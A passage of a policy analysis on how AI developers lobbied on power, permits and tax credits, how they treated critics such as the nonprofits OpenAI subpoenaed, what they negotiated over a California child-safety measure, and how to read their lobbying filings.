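On 27 October 2025, in response to a White House request for information about regulations that hold back AI, Chris Lehane urged the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year (Lehane, 2025). The United States had added 51 gigawatts in 2024 and China 429, a difference he called the "electron gap". His target covered the whole economy, including replacing old power plants, but one year's additions would still be twice what Anthropic thought American AI would need in total by 2028. OpenAI's own commitment under Stargate, the project Altman had announced at the White House that January, was 10 gigawatts.

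Lehane wanted shorter reviews under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, a standard permit for some data center campuses, and uniform rules for their backup generators. He also asked for quicker grid connections for large customers that agree to cut their use when power is short. Such agreements could also help other customers, because utilities build the grid for its busiest hours, and a data center that draws less power during those hours needs fewer new lines and power plants.

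His main tax request was to expand a credit that pays companies 35 percent of what they invest in American chip factories. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that he wanted the White House to work with Congress to extend it to grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers. If its full cost qualified, a $10 billion data center would earn its owner a $3.5 billion credit. OpenAI put investment in the six Stargate sites it had announced at more than $400 billion over three years, so the credit on those sites alone could reach $140 billion.

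Lehane also proposed grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid parts and raw materials, federal loans for transmission lines, and a national reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials. He repeated OpenAI's March request that companies that voluntarily cooperate with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. Newsom had signed SB 53 four weeks earlier.

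### The "backstop" remark

Nine days after the letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was looking for support from banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources. She mentioned "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Friar said this lowers the cost of borrowing and lets a company borrow more against the same amount of its own capital. She answered "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

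She retracted this on LinkedIn the same day, writing: "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*). The next day Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

The October letter supports the retraction on guarantees, since Lehane had requested them for manufacturers, not data centers. Altman made one exception, for chip factories, where OpenAI had discussed federal guarantees. But Lehane had also asked for public money for data centers through the tax credit. Altman called the credit "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", according to LexisNexis. A guarantee costs taxpayers money mainly if the borrower fails, whereas a tax credit costs them money even if the project succeeds, so the credit could easily be more expensive.

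In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, a request closer to what Friar described. She also observed that Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but not for the rest of the industry's.

Altman had already answered similar criticism by saying that the proposals were meant for the whole sector, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025). OpenAI would still have been among the biggest beneficiaries. It had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, with annualized revenue of about $20 billion, and its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. Friar's retraction was therefore accurate in a narrow sense, but OpenAI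 still wanted public help paying for data centers.

### What the other companies asked for

Anthropic had published its own proposals three months before Lehane's letter.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, for all uses | At least 50 gigawatts for AI by 2028 |
| Environmental review | Faster reviews, with exemptions for projects that have little impact | One broad review covering many data centers, with exemptions for some energy projects |
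| Federal land | Faster reviews for projects built there | Leases for data centers, which would avoid state and local zoning |
| Grid connection | Priority for customers that can cut their use | Reforms with utilities, and compulsory connections if national security requires them |
| Public finance | Loans, guarantees and grants for suppliers; a reserve of raw materials | Loans and guarantees for makers of grid parts and turbines; a reserve of those products |
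| Tax credit for data centers | Yes | Not in the summary of its proposals |

Google asked for faster permits and more transmission lines in its submission to the AI Action Plan. At the May 2025 Senate hearing, Microsoft's Brad Smith complained that a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. Meta's requests are harder to document, but it has a large stake in these policies. It plans to build a $1 billion data center in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000, and the site could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts.

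Every developer needs electricity, so these requests reveal little about how seriously a company takes the dangers of AI. Anthropic also makes a security argument for building in the United States. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* warned that a power shortage could push developers overseas, where foreign adversaries might get hold of their technology.

The requests show that neither company treated its own warnings as a reason to build more slowly. Anthropic told the government that models become predictably more capable as developers use more computing power and energy to train them. So when it asked for 50 gigawatts, it was asking for help to reach sooner the kind of systems it considers dangerous. This can be reconciled with Amodei's call for slowing frontier development, because he did not make it until 14 months later and data centers also run finished models for customers.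 But if electricity is plentiful, any slowdown has to come from something other than a power shortage.

Anthropic's proposals also suggest that it was defending a particular kind of state law rather than state authority in general. In June 2025 Amodei opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, and a month later the company suggested using federal land and federal transmission powers to avoid state and local reviews. These positions are consistent, since a state may write good safety rules without being well placed to judge a national power line.

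A better test of a developer's priorities would be whether it accepts safety duties as a condition of receiving federal land, permits or credit. Lehane did not offer to accept any in return for the tax credit.

### What the federal government provided

President Trump signed an order on data center permits on 23 July 2025. He told agencies to speed up permits and to encourage projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what the projects produce, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*. Latham & Watkins' *A Golden Age of Data Center Dominance* (2025) reports that the order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. On 24 July, the Energy Department chose four federal sites for possible data centers.

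The administration's response to Friar looks odd because agencies had already been under instructions for more than three months to offer loan guarantees to data center projects. David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI, and officials indicated that they were not considering a backstop for AI infrastructure loans, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Friar had described a guarantee agreed in advance, which isn't a bailout.

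The order gave the companies much of what they wanted, though they may not have had to push hard for it. In January 2025, President Biden had also offered federal land for AI data centers. Later that year, the Energy Department asked federal regulators to write standard rules for connecting very large customers to the grid, a step Lehane welcomed in his letter.

Other federal decisions made power scarcer. The tax law Trump signed in July 2025 cut credits for wind and solar projects. E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* cites a BloombergNEF forecast that the law would reduce new wind, solar and storage by about 117 gigawatts through 2030. On the day the AI Action Plan came out, the Energy Department canceled a conditional loan for the Grain Belt Express, a long-distance transmission line that would carry renewable power from the Great Plains. Lehane's letter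 did not ask the administration to reverse either decision, though a company seeking more power had good reason to ask. The company may have been protecting its relationship with Trump.

### Bills, bans and ballots

Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* explains that data centers can raise other people's bills because utilities may have to build lines and substations for them, and because the extra demand pushes up the price of power. Willison (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity near data centers cost as much as 267 percent more than five years earlier. That figure is the top of the range, and wholesale power is only one part of a household bill, so it doesn't measure how much household bills rose.

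Tax breaks are another grievance. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A local organizer told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving billions to data centers while their schools were closing for lack of money.

Some local governments stopped data center construction. Near Los Angeles, three cities enacted temporary moratoria and Alhambra banned data centers (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In June 2026, 88 percent of voters in neighboring Monterey Park approved a ban that only another vote can lift (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). In September, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits.

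In November, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ohio held 21 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Piqua's voters recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed Meta's data center, and Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

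Not all of the 41 measures were bans. Ballotpedia (2026) describes one in Janesville, Wisconsin, that would require voters to approve projects above $450 million on parts of an industrial site. The places that held votes weren't a random sample, since people rarely put a measure on the ballot where nobody is worried. But in an exit poll cited by Stanciuc, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, which suggests that opposition is widespread.

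*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and land use among voters' concerns. These were not votes on AI safety, and a company's position on SB 1047 does nothing to reduce those concerns. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned for a data center moratorium until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. OpenAI's Stargate project has a 1.8-gigawatt site under construction in the state, and another site, of 6.4 gigawatts, is mostly for Anthropic. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity.

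### Promises to pay for power

By the time of these votes, the large developers had all promised to protect other electricity customers from the costs of their power use. Microsoft did so first, and Anthropic followed in February 2026. Constellation Research saw both promises as attempts to head off local opposition. Anthropic said it would pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers needed and try to add as much new power as they used. Until that power was available, it said it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand had raised prices, and cover the difference. It promised only to explore further steps for capacity it leases in existing data centers, which is a sizable gap because Anthropic runs much of its work on other companies' computers.

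On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades. Anthropic did not sign, possibly because Trump had ordered the government to stop using the company's products days earlier.

The pledge's most useful term for other customers is a promise to pay for power and grid equipment even if the companies don't use them. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines for a data center and plans to recover the money in equal payments over 20 years. If the data center closes after five years, $450 million is still unpaid, and the utility will probably try to collect it from everyone else. Under the pledge, the developer would keep paying.

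By July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed the pledge, but it remained voluntary and nonbinding, according to Boak and Daly (2026) in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*. They found it unclear whether customers would save any money. A promise becomes enforceable when a developer puts it in a contract with a utility, or when state regulators approve a special rate that requires large customers to cover their own costs. The companies did commit to negotiating such rates. Patel (2026) reported in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that Congress was also working on legal protections in July. Without a federal law, a household's protection depends on the terms its own utility and state regulators obtain.

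## How developers treat advocacy groups and critics

In state capitals, much of the pressure on developers comes from small nonprofits that promote safety bills and publicly criticize the companies. In 2025 OpenAI used its litigation with Elon Musk to demand internal records from at least seven nonprofits. One was Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, the California transparency bill that legislators were still debating.

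### The lawsuit behind the subpoenas

Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. In February 2025 he also offered to buy it for $97.4 billion. The board unanimously rejected the offer, and OpenAI called it a "sham bid" meant to obstruct its fundraising, according to Fortune (2025). On 9 April OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against him, and in August a judge let them proceed. That month OpenAI told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg about the bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent. OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to ask what Musk had done to it and who else was involved.

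In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Either side's lawyer can also demand documents from outsiders by issuing a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval. If the recipient objects in writing, the side that wants the documents must persuade a judge to order their release. A judge can also cancel or narrow a subpoena that places an undue burden on the recipient. Many recipients hand over very little, but they usually need a lawyer to achieve that.

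### What OpenAI asked for

On 19 August 2025, a man brought legal documents to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Johnston was away and received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for his organization. That month a sheriff's deputy also served Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The other known recipients were Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the Future of Life Institute.

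Four of OpenAI's nine requests were not limited to evidence of links to Musk or Zuckerberg, although early press reports suggested that OpenAI wanted only such evidence. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the full list in October, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces it.

| Subject of the request | Which documents OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|
| Encode's founding | Those on any involvement by Musk |
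| Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Those on coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute |
| Messages about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Those exchanged with the same people and groups |
| Gifts, grants, loans and investments | Those on money from Musk or his organizations |
| Encode's funding | Enough to show every donor, amount and date |
| OpenAI's governance and structure | All |
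| SB 53 and its potential impact on OpenAI | All |
| An open letter to OpenAI | Those on any involvement by Musk |
| Attempts to buy OpenAI | Those on any bid |

OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for its documents on two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit.

The SB 53 request was especially sensitive because the bill protected whistleblowers. Calvin said the request covered his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project had relied on confidential conversations with former employees for *The OpenAI Files*, a report on the company's history. If the groups had fully complied, OpenAI could have learned which of its former staff were talking to its critics.

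Mowshowitz, who calls his legal analysis amateur, cites two precedents against such broad demands. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a federal appeals court protected a ballot campaign's internal messages from discovery, because people may avoid political groups if opponents can read their messages. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the state. Neither case gives advocacy groups complete secrecy, and an email to a legislator is less clearly protected than an internal memo.

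### Kwon's defense

Calvin told the full story on X on 10 October, after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. He told Goldman (2025), for *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he had waited because he wanted the debate to be about the bill's merits. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode.

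Kwon replied the same day. Encode had filed an amicus brief (an outsider's advice to a court on a legal question) supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said this raised questions about who was funding Encode's work, and that anyone who enters a lawsuit can expect a subpoena. Michael Page, a former litigator, once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring with several of the subpoenaed groups. He answered that filing a brief does not make a group a party to the case, that subpoenaing a nonprofit for filing one is highly unusual, and that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed a brief.

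Kwon said OpenAI issued the other subpoenas because the groups had campaigned against the restructuring and might have had Musk's backing. By that reasoning, OpenAI could have subpoenaed almost any critic of its plans. Page pointed out that Encode and those three groups had all publicly criticized Musk. The San Francisco Foundation says it told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

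Kwon also said that requests for "all" documents are standard, and that lawyers on both sides then narrow them. That is often true, but OpenAI's lawyers had limited their request about the open letter to documents on Musk's involvement. They could have limited the SB 53 request the same way if they only wanted to know whether he was behind the bill.

His claim that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" is defensible only in a narrow sense. OpenAI isn't known to have asked legislators to reject the bill or Newsom to veto it. But its August letter to Newsom asked for terms that would have left the bill with little effect on OpenAI.

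The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered such cases for 20 years without hearing of a company behaving this way. He suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon could have said so, but he defended the subpoenas as routine.

The timing suggests that SB 53 was not OpenAI's main target. OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute on 2 October, three days after Newsom had signed the bill. The recipients had more in common in their opposition to the restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware were then reviewing, than in their support for any safety law. Still, OpenAI used the lawsuit to seek the private messages of people who were lobbying for a bill that would regulate it.

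### Reactions inside OpenAI and in court

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He thought Musk really was trying to harm the company, but warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member who had tried to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Kwon pointed out that OpenAI had told employees they were free to disagree with it publicly about SB 1047.

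The court had begun to limit OpenAI's wider search for evidence before most of this became public. In August a judge who had allowed discovery into Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI was seeking. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery on the bid and on any role Meta had played in it. That decision weakened part of the reason for questioning the nonprofits, but no court is known to have ruled on the subpoenas they received.

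Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon, however, described civil exchanges between the two sides' lawyers, and said in October that discovery had closed. Musk lost the lawsuit in 2026 because he sued too late, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs' motion to get depositions* (2026). So the verdict doesn't settle whether he helped any of OpenAI's critics.

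The subpoenas burdened the groups even though OpenAI got few documents. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thinks saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston, whose organization had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, tried to buy legal insurance afterward. Every insurer refused, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

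Grimmelmann also compared the subpoenas to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticized X, the social network that is now part of xAI. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech, and in 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case, writing that it was about punishing the group for its speech. X went further than OpenAI by suing a critic directly. OpenAI could demand the nonprofits' records only because it was already in court with Musk, so a developer that hasn't subpoenaed its critics may have lacked the opportunity rather than shown restraint.

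### Who pays for the critics

OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Calvin thought the company had "a hard time believing" that people could simply care about the issue.

O'Leary also filed a complaint with California's Fair Political Practices Commission against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which had supported a bill that could have hindered the restructuring. She accused the coalition of breaking lobbying law and hiding ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). The complaint doesn't prove the accusation, but it was a fairer way to pursue it than a subpoena, because a neutral regulator would decide which records to examine and OpenAI would not receive the group's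 private messages. In April 2026, Kwon similarly asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk himself for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

Musk has one old link to a subpoenaed group. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. That gift is a reason to ask the institute about later ones, but it is not evidence that Musk has links to Encode or to a one-person organization in Oklahoma.

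The other common accusation is that safety groups work for Anthropic, a version of David Sacks's charge that the company uses fear to get favorable regulation. The suspicion has a financial basis. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He is also the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has funded many AI safety organizations.

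Lawmakers should know when an advocacy group and a company share a donor. But a shared donor doesn't show that the company controls the group, since donors often look for people who already agree with them. A better test of control is whether the group opposes the company when their aims differ. Encode did so in October 2026, when Calvin publicly attacked Anthropic's draft bill.

The industry's side has more money and some of the same secrecy about donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a network that campaigned against Alex Bores. Its advocacy arm does not have to name its donors. The network started in the same month that OpenAI's lawyers were demanding a complete donor list from Encode.

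Critics have also made careless claims about funding. Tech Oversight's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?* lists OpenAI itself as "bankrolling" Leading the Future, although the known link is personal donations from Brockman and his wife.

### The California child-safety measure

OpenAI dealt very differently with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. Californians can put a proposed law or constitutional amendment on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. Common Sense planned a measure for November 2026 that included new bans on children using certain AI systems. OpenAI planned a rival measure that largely restated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Under the terms of both measures, if voters approved both, only the one with more votes would take effect.

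That clause made OpenAI's proposal a threat to the stricter one. Many voters who want to protect children would support both. If 58 percent approved Common Sense's measure and 60 percent approved OpenAI's, the new bans would fail despite majority support. Common Sense also knew it might have to campaign against a far richer opponent.

On 9 January 2026 the two sides dropped their proposals and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the merged text, which required companies to:

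- use technology to estimate or check users' ages;
- prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance;
- give parents control over their children's use of AI;
- stop targeting advertisements at children.

The text also banned sharing children's data without parental consent, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). OpenAI's own proposal had mostly repeated current law, so these provisions were substantial concessions.

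Common Sense gave up two parts of its original plan, a school cellphone ban and a right for families to sue major AI companies, according to an account republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The account also cites two people with knowledge of the deal, who said OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million to get the measure on the ballot. The right to sue was the more important loss, because without it families would depend more on state officials to enforce the new rules. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill with a liability shield that spring, which gives some reason to think that limiting lawsuits mattered to the company, although it later disowned the shield.

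Two other child-safety advocates, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, circulated a letter to lawmakers criticizing the compromise. LAist reports the objection that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. Because the measure would have amended the state constitution, changing it later would normally have required another statewide election rather than only a vote of the legislature, so a weak provision could have lasted for years.

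### Working with critics

OpenAI also sought advice from nonprofits during its restructuring. In April 2025 it appointed outside advisers to a commission on the future of its nonprofit arm. Fortune (2025) suggested that the commission might mostly encourage other charities to use OpenAI's products. Johnston complained that OpenAI boasted of "listening sessions" with civil society, then sent legal demands to groups that had organized an open letter about the same subject. The San Francisco Foundation says OpenAI's representatives did not answer its questions about the restructuring when they met. Such consultation is weak evidence of good faith unless the company answers questions or changes its plans.

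There is better evidence from negotiations over bills. Calvin, who later accused OpenAI of intimidation, credited some of the 2024 amendments to SB 1047 to conversations with industry and academics. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while Encode was campaigning for it. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed an audit law that another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, had helped shape.

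## Lobbying budgets and trade associations

The nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed had very few staff, and one had a single employee. In the first quarter of 2026, six of the companies these nonprofits watch had a combined 307 federal lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 88 and Meta had 86. Thirty of the 307 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, so companies that disagree about a bill may be paying the same firm.

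### What the companies report

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most of the 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. Most of the 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 total is the sum of the amounts in its own reports, as reproduced by LegiList.

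| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 13.10 (all of Alphabet) | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | About 2.3 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | Nearly 3 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

xAI has no row because it now belongs to SpaceX, which also lobbies on rockets and satellites.

The smaller budgets have grown fastest. Anthropic spent about $210,000 in 2023 and $720,000 in 2024. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024 and more than seven times as much in 2025, when it was fighting over the H20 chip and the GAIN AI Act. Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report.

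Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the quarter, 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This is an exaggeration, since Anthropic has given at least $20 million to a group that wants stronger rules.

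### Why published totals differ

If spending rose 22 percent to $7.5 million, the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own reports for that quarter total only $4.42 million. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure includes fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

A company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include what it pays outside firms in its quarterly total. Each firm also files a report on the same client and lists the same money as income. Anthropic's reports for late 2025 show how this can inflate a tally. The company reported $840,000 for the fourth quarter, but the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.1 million. Suppose the difference of $260,000 was outside fees:

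| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Use Anthropic's own report | $580,000 in-house + $260,000 in fees | $840,000 |
| Add the outside firms' reports to it | $840,000 + $260,000 | $1.1 million |

The second method counts the fees twice. Anthropic employed outside firms that quarter. One of them, Aquia Group, reported $240,000 from the company over four filings, according to Congress.wiki.

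Counting only the reports that companies file themselves can understate their spending. Anthropic filed none for 2023, so its total for that year would be zero instead of about $210,000. The safest rule is to use the company's own report where one exists and the outside firms' reports otherwise.

Amended filings can also lead to double counting. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and then corrected it to $920,000, so adding every row in the database gives about $4 million for the year instead of $3.1 million.

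Even accurate lobbying reports may not cover the same spending. Anthropic uses the lobbying law's definition of lobbying, which leaves out state lobbying, while Nvidia uses the tax code's, which includes it. ProPublica warns that some organizations also report spending that isn't lobbying, such as other legal work. Google's total depends on which businesses the analyst counts. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios gives $2.9 million for Google, while Munis (2026) gives $4.13 million for Alphabet, including its subsidiaries.

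State lobbying is mostly recorded in separate registers, such as California's, where Meta and Google reported spending nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024.

### Why Meta's total is not an AI budget

Google and Meta also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and children's safety online, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Their lobbying reports list these issues but give a single total for all of them. Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying in early 2026, when it also lost two court cases over harm to children, and nobody outside the company can say how much of that money went to AI.

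Lobbying filings don't break spending down by issue, so researchers have tried other ways to measure AI lobbying. Congress.wiki divides each filing's amount evenly among the issues it lists. By that method, a $6 million report listing 20 issues, one of them AI, would count as $300,000 of AI lobbying, even if AI took up half the lobbyists' time. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts lobbyists instead, and found that more than 3,500, a quarter of all those registered federally, reported working on AI in 2025. It included any lobbyist with a disclosure that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers, so someone who made one call about a data center counted as much as someone who worked on AI all year.

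Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders. That sum includes fees from clients in every industry but excludes the salaries of companies' own lobbyists.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying totals are much closer to their spending on AI lobbying, because AI is their whole business. But their lobbyists work on copyright, power supply and government contracts as well as safety rules.

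### Compared with elections and revenue

These sums are small compared with the election money. Anthropic gave Public First Action nearly three times what the company reported spending on federal lobbying from January 2024 through June 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future nearly five times what OpenAI spent on lobbying from January 2025 through June 2026.

The companies' lobbying budgets are very small relative to their revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The $7.5 million that the three companies together spent on lobbying is less than 0.05 percent of that. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months ending in July, and its second-quarter lobbying spending was less than 0.002 percent of that amount.

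A company with a small lobbying budget can still be influential. The money mainly pays for staff who know the issue and can get meetings, and a few such people can be enough to get draft clauses to the relevant offices, as Anthropic did with its bill. The growth in spending is therefore better evidence of how much the companies think is at stake in Washington than of what they obtained there.

### What one filing reveals

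Anthropic's unusually detailed filing for the first quarter of 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), lists the AI Overwatch Act, the diffusion rule, a children's safety bill, the annual defense bill and a bill to create a commission on the future of the economy. It also lists Defense Department procurement and "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy", so Anthropic was taking its dispute with the Pentagon to Congress and the White House as well as to court. The company also lobbied on the budgets of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which fits its request for better data on AI's economic effects.

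The filing names seven lobbyists. One was President Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another worked for a member of the House until January 2026, the first month the filing covers.

Anthropic's lobbying filing doesn't show which side the company took on any issue. The entry for the AI Overwatch Act reads "matters related to export controls and model distillation", which an opponent of the bill could also have written. Readers know that Anthropic favors tighter controls only because it has said so elsewhere. Another entry, on AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", could cover a bill that would strengthen state laws or one that would abolish them. Anthropic also repeated nearly the same list under three headings (computers, science and defense) without dividing the $1.56 million among them.

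OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, reveals even less. One of its three descriptions reads, in full, "Artificial intelligence, copyright". It cites no bill numbers, although companies are supposed to give them where there are any. Congress was arguing that quarter over the GAIN AI Act and whether to put preemption in the defense bill, but the filing doesn't show whether OpenAI's four lobbyists worked on either.

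### Who belongs to the associations, and who pays

Companies also pay for lobbying that other organizations do in their own names. These are some of the groups involved in the AI disputes:

| Group | Who belongs or pays | Conduct on AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | Large internet companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon | Asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies it calls partners, including Google | Asked Newsom to veto SB 1047; lobbied against SB 53 |
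| TechNet | Technology companies, including Nvidia | Opposed the audit duty in Illinois |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Businesses in every industry; it publishes no full list | Surveyed experts on an antitrust exemption for AI companies |
| American Innovators Network | Startups, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed the audit duty in Illinois |

The public rarely learns how much each member of a trade association pays in dues. A member's own lobbying total already includes the part of its dues that paid for lobbying, so adding the association's total can count that money twice. Adding outside firms' fees can cause the same double counting.

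Nvidia publishes the names of its associations, TechNet among them, but that doesn't show what it thought of the audit duty in Illinois.

A member can also wait to take a position until a bill's outcome is known. Chamber of Progress, whose members included Meta in 2024, lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Meta called the law a positive step only after Newsom signed it.

Investor-backed groups raise a similar problem. A legislator who hears that audits would burden startups may assume this is small companies' view, when a large venture capital firm is helping to pay for the message. The startups may well share the concern, but the Illinois audit requirement didn't apply to small companies.

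### The letter against SB 1047

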